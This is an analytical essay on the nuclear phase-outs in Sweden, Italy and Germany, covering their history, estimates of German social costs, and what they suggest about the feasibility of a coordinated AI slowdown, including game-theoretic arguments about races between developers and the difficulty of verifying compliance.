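# Nuclear power phase-outs in Sweden, Italy and Germany as lessons for an AI slowdown

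## How did Sweden, Italy and Germany decide to give up nuclear power, and did they do it?

A nuclear phase-out is a political decision to close a country's existing nuclear power plants, at once or by a set date, and to build no more. Sweden made this decision in 1980, Italy after a referendum in 1987, and Germany twice, around the turn of the century and again in 2011. All three now come up in arguments about an AI slowdown, which is any deliberate reduction in the pace at which companies and states develop the most capable AI systems, from a required wait between models to a full halt. Some people cite the phase-outs as proof that a society can turn down a technology it would have profited from. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI, concludes from nuclear power that "Technological development is not inevitable."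 Others cite the phase-outs as a warning that fear and regulation can destroy something valuable. The debate often confuses a government's decision to shut working reactors with safety rules that make new ones too expensive to build. Both arguments also depend on what the three countries did, and what Sweden did was not much like what its Parliament had announced.

### Sweden

Sweden has hardly any fossil fuel, and in the early 1970s its industry, utilities and government planned to build 24 reactors. The historian Arne Kaijser describes how fast this consensus broke in *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (ed. Kirchhof, 2020). Hannes Alfvén, a Nobel laureate in physics who had sat on the board of the state-controlled Atomic Energy Company, turned against the technology and won over Thorbjörn Fälldin, the leader of the Centre Party. A 1975 energy bill cut the plan to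 13 reactors by 1990. Fälldin became prime minister the next year, and his coalition collapsed over nuclear power in 1978.

Activists then began a petition for a referendum. The pro-nuclear parties, which had a large majority in Parliament, opposed it, arguing that the subject was too complicated for a popular vote. On 28 March 1979, during the petition drive, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. Within a week or so Olof Palme, who led the Social Democrats, endorsed a referendum, and the Conservatives and Liberals soon followed. A separate vote would keep the accident from dominating that September's general election.

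Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power on 23 March 1980. Voters had three options, or "lines", because the Social Democrats did not want to support the same text as the Conservatives. Opponents of nuclear power had expected a choice between phasing it out and expanding it.

| Option | Main backers | Proposal | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Conservatives | Run at most twelve reactors, then phase them out as jobs and welfare allow | 18.9% |
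| Line 2 | Social Democrats, Liberals | The same, plus public ownership of the plants and energy-saving measures | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Centre Party, Communists, anti-nuclear movement | Close the six working reactors within ten years and start no others | 38.7% |

None of the three lines proposed keeping nuclear power indefinitely. Bergenäs, in *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out Policy*, calls that omission "a major flaw" because some prominent Swedes wanted an indefinite programme, and names the former foreign minister Hans Blix as one of them. But Blix was a leading spokesman for Line 2. Swedes who liked nuclear power could vote for Line 1 or 2 without much discomfort, because neither text set a date for the phase-out and both made it depend on the country's need for electricity.

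The title of Kaijser's chapter calls the vote "The Referendum that Preserved Nuclear Power", and the reactor counts support this. On the day of the vote, six reactors were running. Four more were finished but had no fuel, because politicians had postponed loading them until after the referendum, and two others were under construction. Lines 1 and 2, which together won 58% of the vote, allowed all twelve to run. The government approved fuel for the four finished reactors within weeks, and the builders rushed the last two into service by 1985. By then nuclear output had tripled since the vote, and Sweden generated more nuclear electricity per inhabitant than any other country. The power companies cut prices to sell it all. About half of the new electricity went into heating houses, although the Line 2 text had proposed a ban on direct electric heating in new homes.

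Twelve reactors is also only one fewer than the 13 envisaged in the 1975 bill, well before the accident. The vote did rule out further expansion, but it is doubtful that this limit mattered much, because ASEA-Atom, the Swedish reactor builder, had received no new order from any country since 1976.

Sweden's Parliament set the 2010 deadline in June 1980, when it turned the result of the advisory referendum into policy. The ballots for Lines 1 and 2 did not mention 2010. Parliament chose that year because a reactor had an expected economic life of 25 years and the last two would start in 1985. The deadline therefore required owners to retire their newest reactors at about the age when they expected to retire them anyway, and Parliament set no timetable for the years before 2010.

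Sweden's first attempt to close reactors followed the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986, which spread fallout over the north and east of the country. The energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, proposed closing two reactors in the mid-1990s. Parliament agreed, and Dahl called the decision "irreversible". Industry and the trade unions fought it, the growth-minded wing of the Social Democrats prevailed over the environmental wing, and in 1991 three parties postponed the start indefinitely. In 1997 a different set of three parties agreed to begin, which led to the closure of the two reactors at Barsebäck in 1999 and 2005. The plant is 20 km from Copenhagen and had irritated Danish governments for decades.

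Those two were the only reactors that the phase-out policy closed. On 5 February 2009 a centre-right government abandoned the policy. The coalition included the Centre Party, which had once been the policy's strongest advocate. According to Bergenäs, 62% of Swedes then supported the nuclear programme and 19% opposed it. In 2010, the deadline for the phase-out, Parliament allowed new reactors to replace old ones at existing sites. Ten reactors were still running, and after upgrades they could generate more electricity than all twelve had in 1985.

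In 2015 the owners of the Ringhals and Oskarshamn plants decided to close their four oldest reactors by 2020, for economic reasons. Electricity was cheap, and stricter safety requirements after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan meant large investments. These four closures were twice as many as had taken place under the phase-out, which Parliament had already dropped. Nobody ordered them, though the economic reasons were not entirely separate from politics, since taxes and subsidies affect what a reactor earns, as Kaijser's chapter in Kirchhof also notes.

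Sweden still has six reactors, and its government now wants more. The 2009 policy offered no public money for new plants, but in May 2025 Parliament passed a law that lets the government finance them, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times. A year later the government decided to take a 60% stake in Videberg Kraft, a company that plans to build three small reactors beside Ringhals (World Nuclear News, *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft*, 2026). It expects the European Commission to approve the aid in late 2027, with the main building work to follow (Demokraatti, *Ruotsi päätti tukea uutta ydinenergiahanketta*, 2026). Another firm has applied for support to build two large reactors at Barsebäck, where crews are still dismantling the old ones (World Nuclear News, *Fourth application for Swedish state support for new nuclear*, 2026). The government received a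 further application in August (Regeringskansliet, *Regeringen tar emot ansökan om stöd till nytt kärnkraftsprojekt*, 2026). All of these steps came before the general election of September 2026.

### Italy

Italy had three power reactors by the mid-1960s, at Latina, Garigliano and Trino Vercellese, and briefly ranked third in the world in nuclear electricity. Expansion was slow after that. The national energy plan of 1975 allowed for as many as twenty large plants by 1985, but later governments kept cutting the number, and local authorities delayed work at the sites. A fourth plant, at Caorso, entered commercial service only in 1981, and work on a fifth, at Montalto di Castro, began in 1982.

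By the time of the referendum, half of this small fleet was already idle. In his chapter on Italy for Kirchhof, Matteo Gerlini writes that Garigliano had closed for good by 1982 and Latina stopped in November 1986. Zampano (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, says Italy operated four reactors before the 1987 vote, but that was true only of an earlier period. The government had not given up on nuclear power, though. About seven months after Chernobyl, Parliament approved a new energy plan with two more reactors at Trino and another 4,000 megawatts of capacity elsewhere.

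The vote came in November 1987. It was an abrogative referendum, a procedure in which Italians can strike out existing provisions of law but cannot enact new ones, and that explains why the questions look so oblique. The Radical Party had proposed three on nuclear power:

- whether to end the power of a committee of ministers to settle the location of a plant when local authorities failed to reply in time;
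- whether to end the payments to local authorities that hosted nuclear or coal plants;
- whether to end the participation of ENEL, the state electricity company, in consortia that built and ran nuclear plants abroad.

A "yes" to all three questions would have made it much harder for Italy to find sites for new reactors, but it would not have banned them or closed any working plants. According to AI Impacts, the anti-nuclear side won 70–80% on each question.

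The result led to a phase-out because of how politicians interpreted it. Gerlini writes that they took it as a mandate to abandon nuclear power altogether, though not all of them did so immediately. In 1988 Giovanni Goria's government ordered work at Montalto di Castro to resume. The Socialists in the coalition objected, and the government fell that year. Its successors converted the site to a conventional power station in 1989. Trino had stopped running in 1987 and shut down permanently in July 1990, by which time all four plants were closed. CIRENE, a small experimental reactor of Italian design, was technically ready to run but never received fuel, and the government closed it in 1994.

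It is hard to say whether Italian voters wanted to give up nuclear power in 1987. Large majorities backed three anti-nuclear proposals a year and a half after Chernobyl, which is decent evidence of the mood, and politicians had some basis for inferring a general rejection. A government more favourable to nuclear power could have read the same results narrowly, but Gerlini finds no significant support for the technology among the parties either then or in 2011.

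The second referendum dealt with nuclear power more directly. A pro-nuclear government had taken office in 2008 and passed a law the next year that could have allowed new plants. On 12 and 13 June 2011, three months after Fukushima, Italians voted on whether to repeal the provisions that would have made a return to nuclear power possible, and 94% chose repeal. Zampano notes that Italy is still one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from its neighbours' nuclear plants.

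Italy's Parliament changed course again on 23 September 2026, when the Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51 with 7 abstentions, to a law on what the government calls sustainable nuclear power. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that it is an enabling law, in which Parliament set the principles and gave the government twelve months to write the decrees on licensing, safety, siting and waste. The law authorises no plant and names no site. Italy still has no national store for its existing radioactive waste, because none of the places found suitable has agreed to take it.

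The environment minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, has mentioned 2033–34 as a possible start for the first plants, but this is not a legal deadline. In November he promised draft decrees by the end of the year, although the government has until October 2027, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Nucleare*. A third referendum is possible, and Alfonso Pecoraro Scanio, a former environment minister, called for one in June, according to Italpress' *Pecoraro Scanio "A 15 anni dalla vittoria nuovo referendum contro nucleare"* (2026).

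### Germany

Germany decided to give up nuclear power through party politics, without ever holding a national referendum. The last closure came nearly five decades after protesters occupied a building site at Wyhl in 1975.

In 1973 the authorities picked Wyhl, a village in Baden near the French border, as the site of a nuclear plant. When petitions failed, local people and supporters from across the border occupied the building site in 1975, and again after work was due to restart. A court withdrew the construction licence in 1977. In 1982 the premier of Baden-Württemberg declared the plant unnecessary, and it was never built. Astrid Mignon Kirchhof and Helmuth Trischler, in their German chapter in Kirchhof, describe Wyhl as the widely accepted starting point of the German anti-nuclear movement. Other protests had mixed results. About 100,000 people demonstrated at Brokdorf, near Hamburg,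 in 1981, but that reactor started up in 1986. At Kalkar, on the Rhine, the builders finished an experimental reactor in 1985, but the state government refused to let it run, and its owners eventually sold the site, which is now an amusement park.

Germany started building no new reactors after 1982. AI Impacts attributes this to regulation, which had raised costs less than in the United States but enough to stop new projects, while Kirchhof and Trischler say more about protest and distrust of the authorities. No federal government decided to phase out nuclear power until about sixteen years after the last construction start, so the phase-out decisions concerned existing reactors.

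Germany first decided to give up nuclear power under the coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 1998, led by Gerhard Schröder. The Social Democrats had promoted nuclear power in the 1950s and 1960s but had since turned against it, and the Greens had grown partly out of the anti-nuclear movement. They agreed on an exit over about twenty years and wrote it into law in 2002. The schedule stayed in place after Schröder's defeat in 2005 because his successor, the Christian Democrat Angela Merkel, at first governed with the Social Democrats. In 2009 Merkel formed a coalition with the Free Democrats, who, like her own party, wanted to undo the exit. In the autumn of 2010 they extended the reactors' lifetimes by twelve years on average.

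The extension lasted a few months. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima, and large anti-nuclear demonstrations followed in Germany. Merkel's government took the oldest reactors off the grid within days. By the summer it had decided that eight of the country's 17 reactors would stay shut and that the rest would close in stages by the end of 2022. Parliament approved the plan by a wide majority. Merkel had roughly restored the 2002 law's end date, which she had just abolished, and this time the main conservative party shared responsibility for the decision.

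The government then kept to the schedule with one exception. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Germany lost much of its gas supply, the government let the last three reactors run through the winter. They closed on 15 April 2023, three and a half months late.

It has since become more acceptable to regret the phase-out. In a 2026 speech quoted by UnHerd, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission and a member of Merkel's cabinet in 2011, said Europe had made "a strategic mistake" in turning away from nuclear power. But Germany has no working power reactor, and in mid-2026 Nuclear Engineering International, a pro-nuclear trade magazine, reported only "whispers" of a return.

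### How far the decisions held

Sources disagree about whether to count Sweden as a country that gave up nuclear power. The introduction to Kirchhof (2020) lists it among the countries that were phasing out nuclear power, a decade after its Parliament had permitted new reactors. AI Impacts, which sorts countries by whether they resisted the technology, treats Germany and Italy as cases of resistance but groups Sweden with the heavy users, with nuclear power supplying over 40% of its electricity. The record of closures supports AI Impacts' grouping, since policy closed only two of Sweden's twelve reactors. Italy's whole fleet was gone within three years of the vote, but this was a much smaller step than the German closures because the fleet was tiny and part of it had already stopped operating. Germany shut 17 reactors, many of them large and in good condition.

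The length of the schedule probably matters. Sweden gave itself thirty years and Germany's first exit law allowed about twenty, and later governments overturned both plans while most of the reactors were still running. Italy finished in three years, and Germany's second exit took just under twelve. A distant deadline leaves time for several changes of government, for memories of an accident to fade and for the losing side to regroup, as Swedish industry and unions did after 1986. But four decisions are too few to establish a rule, and the causation may run the other way, because politicians who don't much want to close reactors are more likely to choose a distant date.

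Swedish and German governments repealed their phase-out policies, and Italian governments have twice legislated for a return to nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International cites reversals of this kind to suggest that closing a country's last plant is "not so final after all". A parliamentary majority can repeal a phase-out, but restoring nuclear power also takes sites, licences, money and a decade or so of construction. Italy is a reason for more caution, because even if its first new plants start in 2033, it will have gone 43 years without a nuclear power station of its own.

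## What did the phase-outs cost?

Most of the evidence on cost comes from Germany, which closed far more capacity than Italy or Sweden. Economists can't observe the cost of a phase-out directly, so they estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running and compare that with what did happen. The difference shows which power plants made up for the lost output. Economists then add up the extra running costs, such as fuel, and the monetary value of the extra carbon dioxide and deaths from air pollution. From this they subtract the value of the lower risk of accidents and the reduction in radioactive waste. The result is the social cost, meaning the cost to everyone and not only to people who pay electricity bills.

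The cost of Germany's 2011 decision depends heavily on what it is compared with. A 2002 law had already set a similar end date, so relative to that law the decision mainly brought some closures forward. The estimates below all compare it with a Germany that kept all its reactors, which makes the cost much higher.

### The main German study

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the closures that followed Fukushima, which removed about half of Germany's nuclear capacity. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) explains their method for general readers. The economists gathered data on electricity production, prices and power plant emissions from 2010 to 2019. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each plant's hourly output from demand, coal and gas prices, renewable output and transmission grid limits. They then used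 the model to simulate every hour twice, once with the closures and once with the reactors still running.

A simple comparison of the years before and after 2011 would have mixed up the effects of the phase-out with those of everything else that changed, such as fuel prices and the number of wind farms. The hourly detail also matters because a reactor runs day and night, and different plants may replace it at three in the morning and on a winter evening.

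Jarvis and colleagues found that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. They estimate the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from earlier deaths caused by local air pollution. (Deschenes gives the same range for health costs alone, but the article gives it for the whole social cost.) Higher wholesale electricity prices also hurt households and businesses, but part of the increase went to the owners of other power plants, so not all of it should be added to the social cost.

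### The older figure of 12 billion dollars

The same three economists had circulated a working paper in 2019 with a higher total of about 12 billion dollars a year, more than 70% of it from deaths. AI Impacts cites their work for annual figures of 1.6 billion dollars in extra operating costs, 1.8 billion in carbon damage and 1,100 additional deaths, along with a gain of 0.2 billion from avoided waste and accident risk. The total depends heavily on the value of a statistical life, the sum economists assign to preventing one expected death.

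| Billion dollars a year | At $2 million per death | At $8 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Carbon damage | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Avoided accident risk and waste | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Subtotal before deaths | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1,100 deaths | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Total | 5.4 | 12.0 |

The right-hand column matches the working paper's total, and deaths make up 73% of that total. AI Impacts therefore probably took its components from the 2019 working paper, although the published article had been out for nine months when AI Impacts wrote.

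At 1.2 dollars to the euro, the published range is about 3.6 to 9.6 billion dollars, which includes only the lower of the table's two totals. A different price per death may explain some of the change, but probably not all of it. If deaths account for most of the cost even at the bottom of the published range, the other components come to less than €1.5 billion there. In the table they come to 3.2 billion dollars, or about €2.7 billion, so some of them must have shrunk as well. The published range is the better one to cite, though AI Impacts' broad conclusion, that Germany accepted costs of billions of dollars and about a thousand deaths a year, doesn't depend on the difference.

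### Objections to the estimate

Germany would have burned less coal if it had built the same wind farms and kept its reactors. Defenders of the phase-out often argue that renewables replaced the lost nuclear output. Renewables did grow from 19% to 46% of electricity production between 2010 and 2022, while fossil fuels fell from 58% to 46%, according to Sauvons le Climat (2023), a French pro-nuclear group. But these totals don't show how much further fossil fuels would have fallen with the reactors still running. The defenders' argument is stronger if the phase-out itself caused some of the investment in renewables, because Germany would then have built fewer wind farms without it. Deschenes writes that, even allowing for this effect, coal and imports replaced most of the lost output.

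The carbon damage is more doubtful. Power companies in the EU must hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU limits the number of allowances. If the limit is tight, extra emissions from German coal plants leave fewer allowances for everyone else, and total emissions don't rise. The carbon damage in the table would then fall from 1.8 billion dollars to zero, leaving 3.6 billion at the lower price per death and 10.2 billion at the higher, though companies elsewhere would pay more to cut their own emissions. Some air pollution would also shift to Germany from other countries, which would burn less coal. But the limit was loose for much of the 2010s, with a large surplus of allowances. The EU later began to cancel some, so part of Germany's extra emissions probably used up allowances that would otherwise have been cancelled. The true carbon cost is likely between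 zero and the full amount.

Germany's electricity imports also cause pollution in the neighbouring countries that supply them. For this kind of reason, *Cross-border impacts of nuclear phase-out policies on the European power system* questions whether purely national plans are efficient or good for the environment (Vargas Aranda, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026).

The least certain number in the table is the 0.2 billion for avoided accidents and waste, because severe accidents are too rare to have a reliable frequency. For the closures to break even, the true benefit would have to be 28 times larger at 2 million dollars per death, and about 60 times larger at 8 million. A rough check suggests that it is unlikely to be that large. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and produced two disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, eight reactors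 have about a 0.1% chance of such a disaster each year. If a disaster cost 500 billion dollars, the expected loss would be around 0.55 billion a year. That is more than the table's figure, but only about a tenth of what the closures would need to break even at 2 million dollars per death.

Two accidents are a tiny sample, and a society may reasonably want to give up more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would think the phase-out worthwhile only if they significantly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident. But Deschenes cites a 2015 survey of Germans in which 81% supported the policy. He suggests that people notice a nuclear accident, while deaths from air pollution are hard to trace to a particular power station.

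### Much larger claims

*What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?* (Emblemsvåg, 2024) considers what would have happened if Germany had kept the reactors it had in 2002, and perhaps built more, instead of investing in wind and solar power. Emblemsvåg estimates that Germany spent €387 billion on renewables between 2002 and 2022, plus €310 billion in subsidies, for a total of €696 billion after rounding. On his figures, keeping the old reactors would have saved about €600 billion. Building new ones as well would have saved €332 billion and cut emissions by a further 73%.

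Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues, who work at Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, including one for solar energy, object that Emblemsvåg's calculation counts most of the money twice. In *Critical response to the scientific article “What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?”*, they compare it to a student who pays €300 a month for a car, gets €200 of that from his parents, and concludes that the car costs €500. The subsidies helped to pay for the same wind turbines and solar panels that Emblemsvåg already counted.

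The objection looks right. Without the subsidies, the saving from keeping and building reactors falls from €332 billion to a little over €20 billion. Emblemsvåg also leaves out financing costs, which are high for new reactors because the owners spend most of the money years before they sell any electricity. Including them could easily eliminate the remaining saving. The saving from just keeping the old reactors falls to about €290 billion. That figure compares the cost of running plants that Germany already had with the cost of buying a new fleet of wind and solar plants, many of which will generate power for years after 2022, so it isn't an estimate of what the phase-out cost.

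Emblemsvåg acknowledged in the article that some subsidies would overlap with direct spending and that he did not know how much. A comment under a post by the International Journal of Sustainable Energy, apparently his, adds that he wanted only a ballpark figure and left out several other costs to compensate, but it does not estimate those costs.

The highest estimate of deaths comes from *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), which Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues wrote for WePlanet, a pro-nuclear campaign group, and the Anthropocene Institute, which promotes clean-energy technology. They estimate that the closures had caused 950 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide and about 24,000 premature deaths by March 2026. They assume that the reactors would have kept producing as much as in 2010, and subtract each year's actual nuclear output. Up to 2023, they count 98% of the difference as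 coal power and the rest as gas. To estimate deaths, they multiply the missing electricity by a standard number of deaths per unit from a 2007 article.

The assumption that coal replaced 98% of the lost nuclear output is hard to accept for the later years. The first edition of the campaign report, by Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, puts the lost output in 2023 at 126 terawatt-hours. If coal replaced 98% of that, the reactors would have displaced roughly all the electricity that German coal plants generated that year, while hardly affecting gas or imports. Two of the same researchers also worked on a much lower estimate. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) uses hourly data and estimates 230 million tonnes and 5,800 deaths, less than a third of the first edition's 733 million tonnes and 19,200 deaths. The campaign report cites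 this hourly analysis as the source of its 98% figure but does not explain why the totals differ so much.

WePlanet's figure of €74 billion is a worse estimate. It is based on a price of €78 a tonne for all emissions since 2011. That was the price of an EU allowance in September 2025, but allowances sold for less than €10 for much of the 2010s. Also, most of what companies pay for allowances goes to governments, which can spend it on something else.

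### Compensation to the utilities

The German government also had to pay the reactors' owners. In 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that they deserved compensation for some of the electricity that the 2002 law had allowed them to generate, and for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government and four utilities settled on about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, got more than half.

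This was a single payment, less than the low estimate of one year's social cost. It also moved money from taxpayers to shareholders, so adding it to the value of the lost electricity would count the same loss twice. But the government could have avoided the part that covered investments by not granting the extension.

### Italy and Sweden

The usual figure for Italy is a claim by the pro-nuclear government elected in 2008 that the phase-out had cost "over €50 billion". AI Impacts quotes this claim without a breakdown of what the sum includes, and converts it to €1.8 billion a year. That rate implies a period of about 28 years, but only 21 years had passed since the referendum. Spread over 21 years, the claimed cost is about €2.4 billion a year.

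The closed plants alone can't plausibly account for a loss of €50 billion. Caorso and Trino, the two largest, had a combined capacity of about 1,100 megawatts. Running 80% of the time, they would have generated about 165 terawatt-hours over those 21 years. The loss would then be about €300 per megawatt-hour, several times the wholesale price of electricity in that period. The government must have been counting reactors that Italy never built, or other consequences such as higher electricity prices for industry. Italy might not have built those reactors even without the vote, because its plans had been shrinking since well before it. The €50 billion figure is best treated as a political claim by people who wanted new reactors.

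The cost of Sweden's phase-out includes only the loss of the two Barsebäck reactors, of about 600 megawatts each, and not the four reactors that their owners closed later. The state compensated Barsebäck's owner, partly with a share in the Ringhals plant. Later upgrades at other plants don't make the cost zero, since Sweden could have carried them out and kept the Barsebäck reactors too. The loss was still small compared with Germany's. Economists also modelled the cost of closing all twelve Swedish reactors, as William Nordhaus did in *The Swedish Nuclear Dilemma* (1997), before either Barsebäck reactor had shut. Such studies may be good forecasts of what a full exit would have done, but Sweden never carried one out, so their estimates aren't part of what its phase-out cost.

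### Which costs are well established

The best-supported finding is that Germany burned more coal and imported more electricity in the 2010s than it would have with its reactors running, and that people died as a result. The number of deaths is less certain. The hourly study by Pineda and colleagues implies about 450 a year if its total covers 2011 to 2023, while AI Impacts cites a figure of 1,100. The published range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year is a reasonable estimate of the social cost for that decade. This is roughly 0.1% to 0.25% of Germany's economic output, a serious but not ruinous loss from one policy.

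That range covers only the first half of the closures. The last six reactors shut between the end of 2021 and April 2023, during or just before an energy crisis, when gas was far more expensive and Germany had many more wind and solar plants. The cost per reactor could have been higher or lower than in the 2010s, and WePlanet's fixed coal share is a poor basis for estimating it.

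## Do the phase-outs show that societies could forgo advanced AI?

People who find hope in the phase-outs argue that economic value doesn't make a technology inevitable, so an AI slowdown is possible. Their evidence is that rich democracies gave up nuclear power even though it was valuable, in Germany's case at a cost of billions of euros a year.

Germany's phase-out is a clear counterexample to the claim that societies always use any profitable technology. To that extent, the phase-outs show that forgoing advanced AI is possible, but "possible" can mean anything from a bare chance to a realistic policy. How much hope they justify depends on how closely an AI slowdown would resemble them.

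### Who makes the argument

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists nuclear energy among technologies that she guesses are very valuable but that have advanced or spread far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. The list also includes human cloning, geoengineering and strep A vaccines, which US regulators kept out of human trials for about three decades. Grace gives no details about nuclear energy and doesn't mention Sweden, Italy or Germany. She uses the list to argue that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces opposing those choices are "feebler than commonly thought".

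Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts case study, goes into the countries themselves. He treats Germany and Italy as examples of a resisted technological temptation, the group's name for a technology that an actor could have gained much from but did not pursue, because of concerns about harms that would not fall directly on that actor. (Germany fits the definition loosely, since Germans were largely afraid of accidents in Germany.) Heninger draws four lessons:

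- Political decisions can determine whether a society uses a technology, so its development is not inevitable.
- Politicians and the public can react decisively to a warning shot, a limited accident that turns opinion against a larger risk, though they don't always react wisely.
- Small groups of advocates can block individual projects and build on that success to create national movements.
- Regulation can drastically slow a technology or even stop it.

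The fourth lesson comes mainly from the United States, which never decided on a phase-out, so that lesson can't support an argument based on Germany and Italy. The second lesson is based on Fukushima, which Heninger calls only "vaguely like" a warning shot.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, makes the broadest case for technological restraint, meaning a decision to delay, limit or abandon a technology. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. His other examples include an early computer network that the Soviet Union cancelled and radiological weapons, which several countries gave up. He suspects that people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget technologies that nobody built or assume that those technologies would never have worked. The essay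 mentions nuclear-powered aircraft and missiles but no power stations, so it can't be cited as evidence of what the phase-outs show.

### What made an exit possible

Accidents alone don't explain the exits, because France and Britain kept their reactors after the same accidents. In *Same events, different trajectories*, Dei, Locatelli and colleagues, industrial engineers at the Politecnico di Milano, compare those two countries with Germany and Italy. They coded 266 documents by theme and checked the results with nuclear experts in two workshops. They identified 21 factors that give a national nuclear industry "momentum", a historian's term for a large technical system's resistance to change. The factors include political support, public money, a developed supply chain and favourable media coverage.

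Their main finding is that the condition of the industry before an accident mattered more than the accident. The French state owned the main power company and had long kept nuclear policy out of public dispute. After Chernobyl, French officials blamed Soviet mismanagement. The British industry began a campaign in 2003 to present nuclear power as a climate measure. In Germany, by contrast, the 2002 law had already banned new plants, and Merkel's 2010 extension left the industry politically weak. Italy's programme had never matured. Oil dependence doesn't explain the difference between Italy and France, because it was similar in 1973, at 75% in Italy and 69% in France.

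Four countries are too few to show which of 21 factors mattered, and the researchers already knew whether each industry had survived when they judged its momentum. They also attributed the phase-outs partly to direct democracy, which explains Italy much better than Germany, where no national referendum took place. But France, which kept nuclear power, is enough to support the central point that an accident abroad does not by itself make a country give up a technology.

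Dei and colleagues do not discuss AI, but their list gives reason to doubt that a warning shot would bring about an AI slowdown. The leading AI companies have plenty of private money, and many governments regard the technology as a source of national strength. In those respects the industry looks more like French nuclear power in 1986 than Italian. An accident might therefore lead to inquiries and stricter safety rules without slowing development. Public opinion could still change this, even without an accident. Austrians voted against opening a finished nuclear plant in 1978, before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

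It is hard to say how much protest contributed to the German phase-out. A researcher who has also taken part in AI protests estimated that protest raised the probability of the 2011–2023 phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. The researcher made this estimate by judgement, without a statistical model, after spending two to four hours on the case.

Whether the estimate is reasonable also depends on which protests we assume never happened. If we remove only the 2011 demonstrations, 10 to 30 points seems reasonable, because the Greens already threatened Merkel's party in state elections. If we remove the whole movement since Wyhl, the estimate looks too low, because there might then have been no Green Party and no 2002 law. The same researcher's figure for Sweden, 1 to 15 points, concerns the nuclear weapons programme that the country abandoned in 1968, so it doesn't apply to the 1980 referendum.

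### Substitutes and neighbours

Germany gave up one way of making electricity, but nobody there had to do without electricity, because other sources replaced the reactors. If advanced AI can do research that people can't do, or can't do for decades, a society that turned it down would have to do without the results or wait decades for them.

This is a serious objection to using the phase-outs as a precedent for never building advanced AI. It is weaker against a slowdown, since people would keep the AI systems they already have and use this year's model instead of next year's. They would have to wait longer for the better model's benefits, and the delay could cause deaths if that model would have sped up medical progress. Germany's record suggests that voters might tolerate such losses, since deaths from a medicine that arrives late are about as hard to trace as deaths from air pollution.

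Neighbouring countries also made the exits easier, because they kept their own reactors and sold electricity to Germany and Italy. A country that stopped developing AI could likewise buy AI services from abroad. Germany already does so to a large extent. In an interview with Peters (2026), *Ich halte Peter Thiels Ideen für extrem abwegig*, its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, blames decades of political failure for the country's dependence on US technology companies.

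Closing a German reactor removes the risk of an accident at that reactor, even if Germany imports nuclear power from France. Most people who want an AI slowdown are worried about systems that could cause harm far from where they were trained. If one country gives up AI while the leading developers carry on, its citizens face nearly the same danger as before. Reducing that danger would require all the leading developers to slow down, wherever they are. The phase-outs are good evidence that a single country can forgo the use of a technology, but they provide little evidence about an agreement among competitors, because Germany, Italy and Sweden never needed one.

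### Competition

When Germany closed its reactors, France could sell it more electricity, but no country gained a decisive advantage. With AI, many people fear that whoever stops first will give a less careful rival lasting economic or military power. Maas describes this fear as a common reason for dismissing restraint, alongside the difficulty of negotiating and enforcing a ban.

Grace replies that AI may not be an arms race in the usual sense, and uses a simple game to explain why. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In this version it always pays to build, whatever the other player does. Grace then adds a 50% chance that any building at all leads to a catastrophe in which both players lose ten units. The average results for one player become:

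| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player's best choice is now to copy the other. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start building, but if one builds, the other should too. With these payoffs, building is better whatever the other player does when the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and holding back is better whatever the other does when it is above 90%.

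Grace acknowledges that the numbers are made up, and real governments have more than two options. The game still shows how the disagreement depends on the size of the risk. Governments will see a race if they think the risk is small, but won't want to win it if they think the risk is very large. If they think it is somewhere in between, each needs to be confident that the other will hold back. The German government didn't need that confidence about France in 2011, because French reactors did not make it more expensive for Germany to close its own and, if anything, made it cheaper.

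Grace also argues that countries with different cultures have often arrived at similar forms of caution without a treaty. Human genetic modification is her best example, since few countries pursue it although it might make them more competitive, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Nuclear power, which she also lists, is a counterexample. Germany and Italy phased it out, but France continued to get about 70% of its electricity from reactors, and AI Impacts reports that China and India were each building ten or more new ones. An AI slowdown that relied on countries becoming cautious without a treaty would fail if even one leading developer kept going, as France did.

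### Checking and reversing

Power reactors are few, large and connected to the grid, so it is easy to tell whether one is running. The biggest AI data centres are also hard to hide, but an inspector can't tell from outside whether a data centre's computers are serving customers or training a more powerful model. A slowdown is harder to check than a halt, because it is a matter of degree. Developers can also improve their methods without building new facilities.

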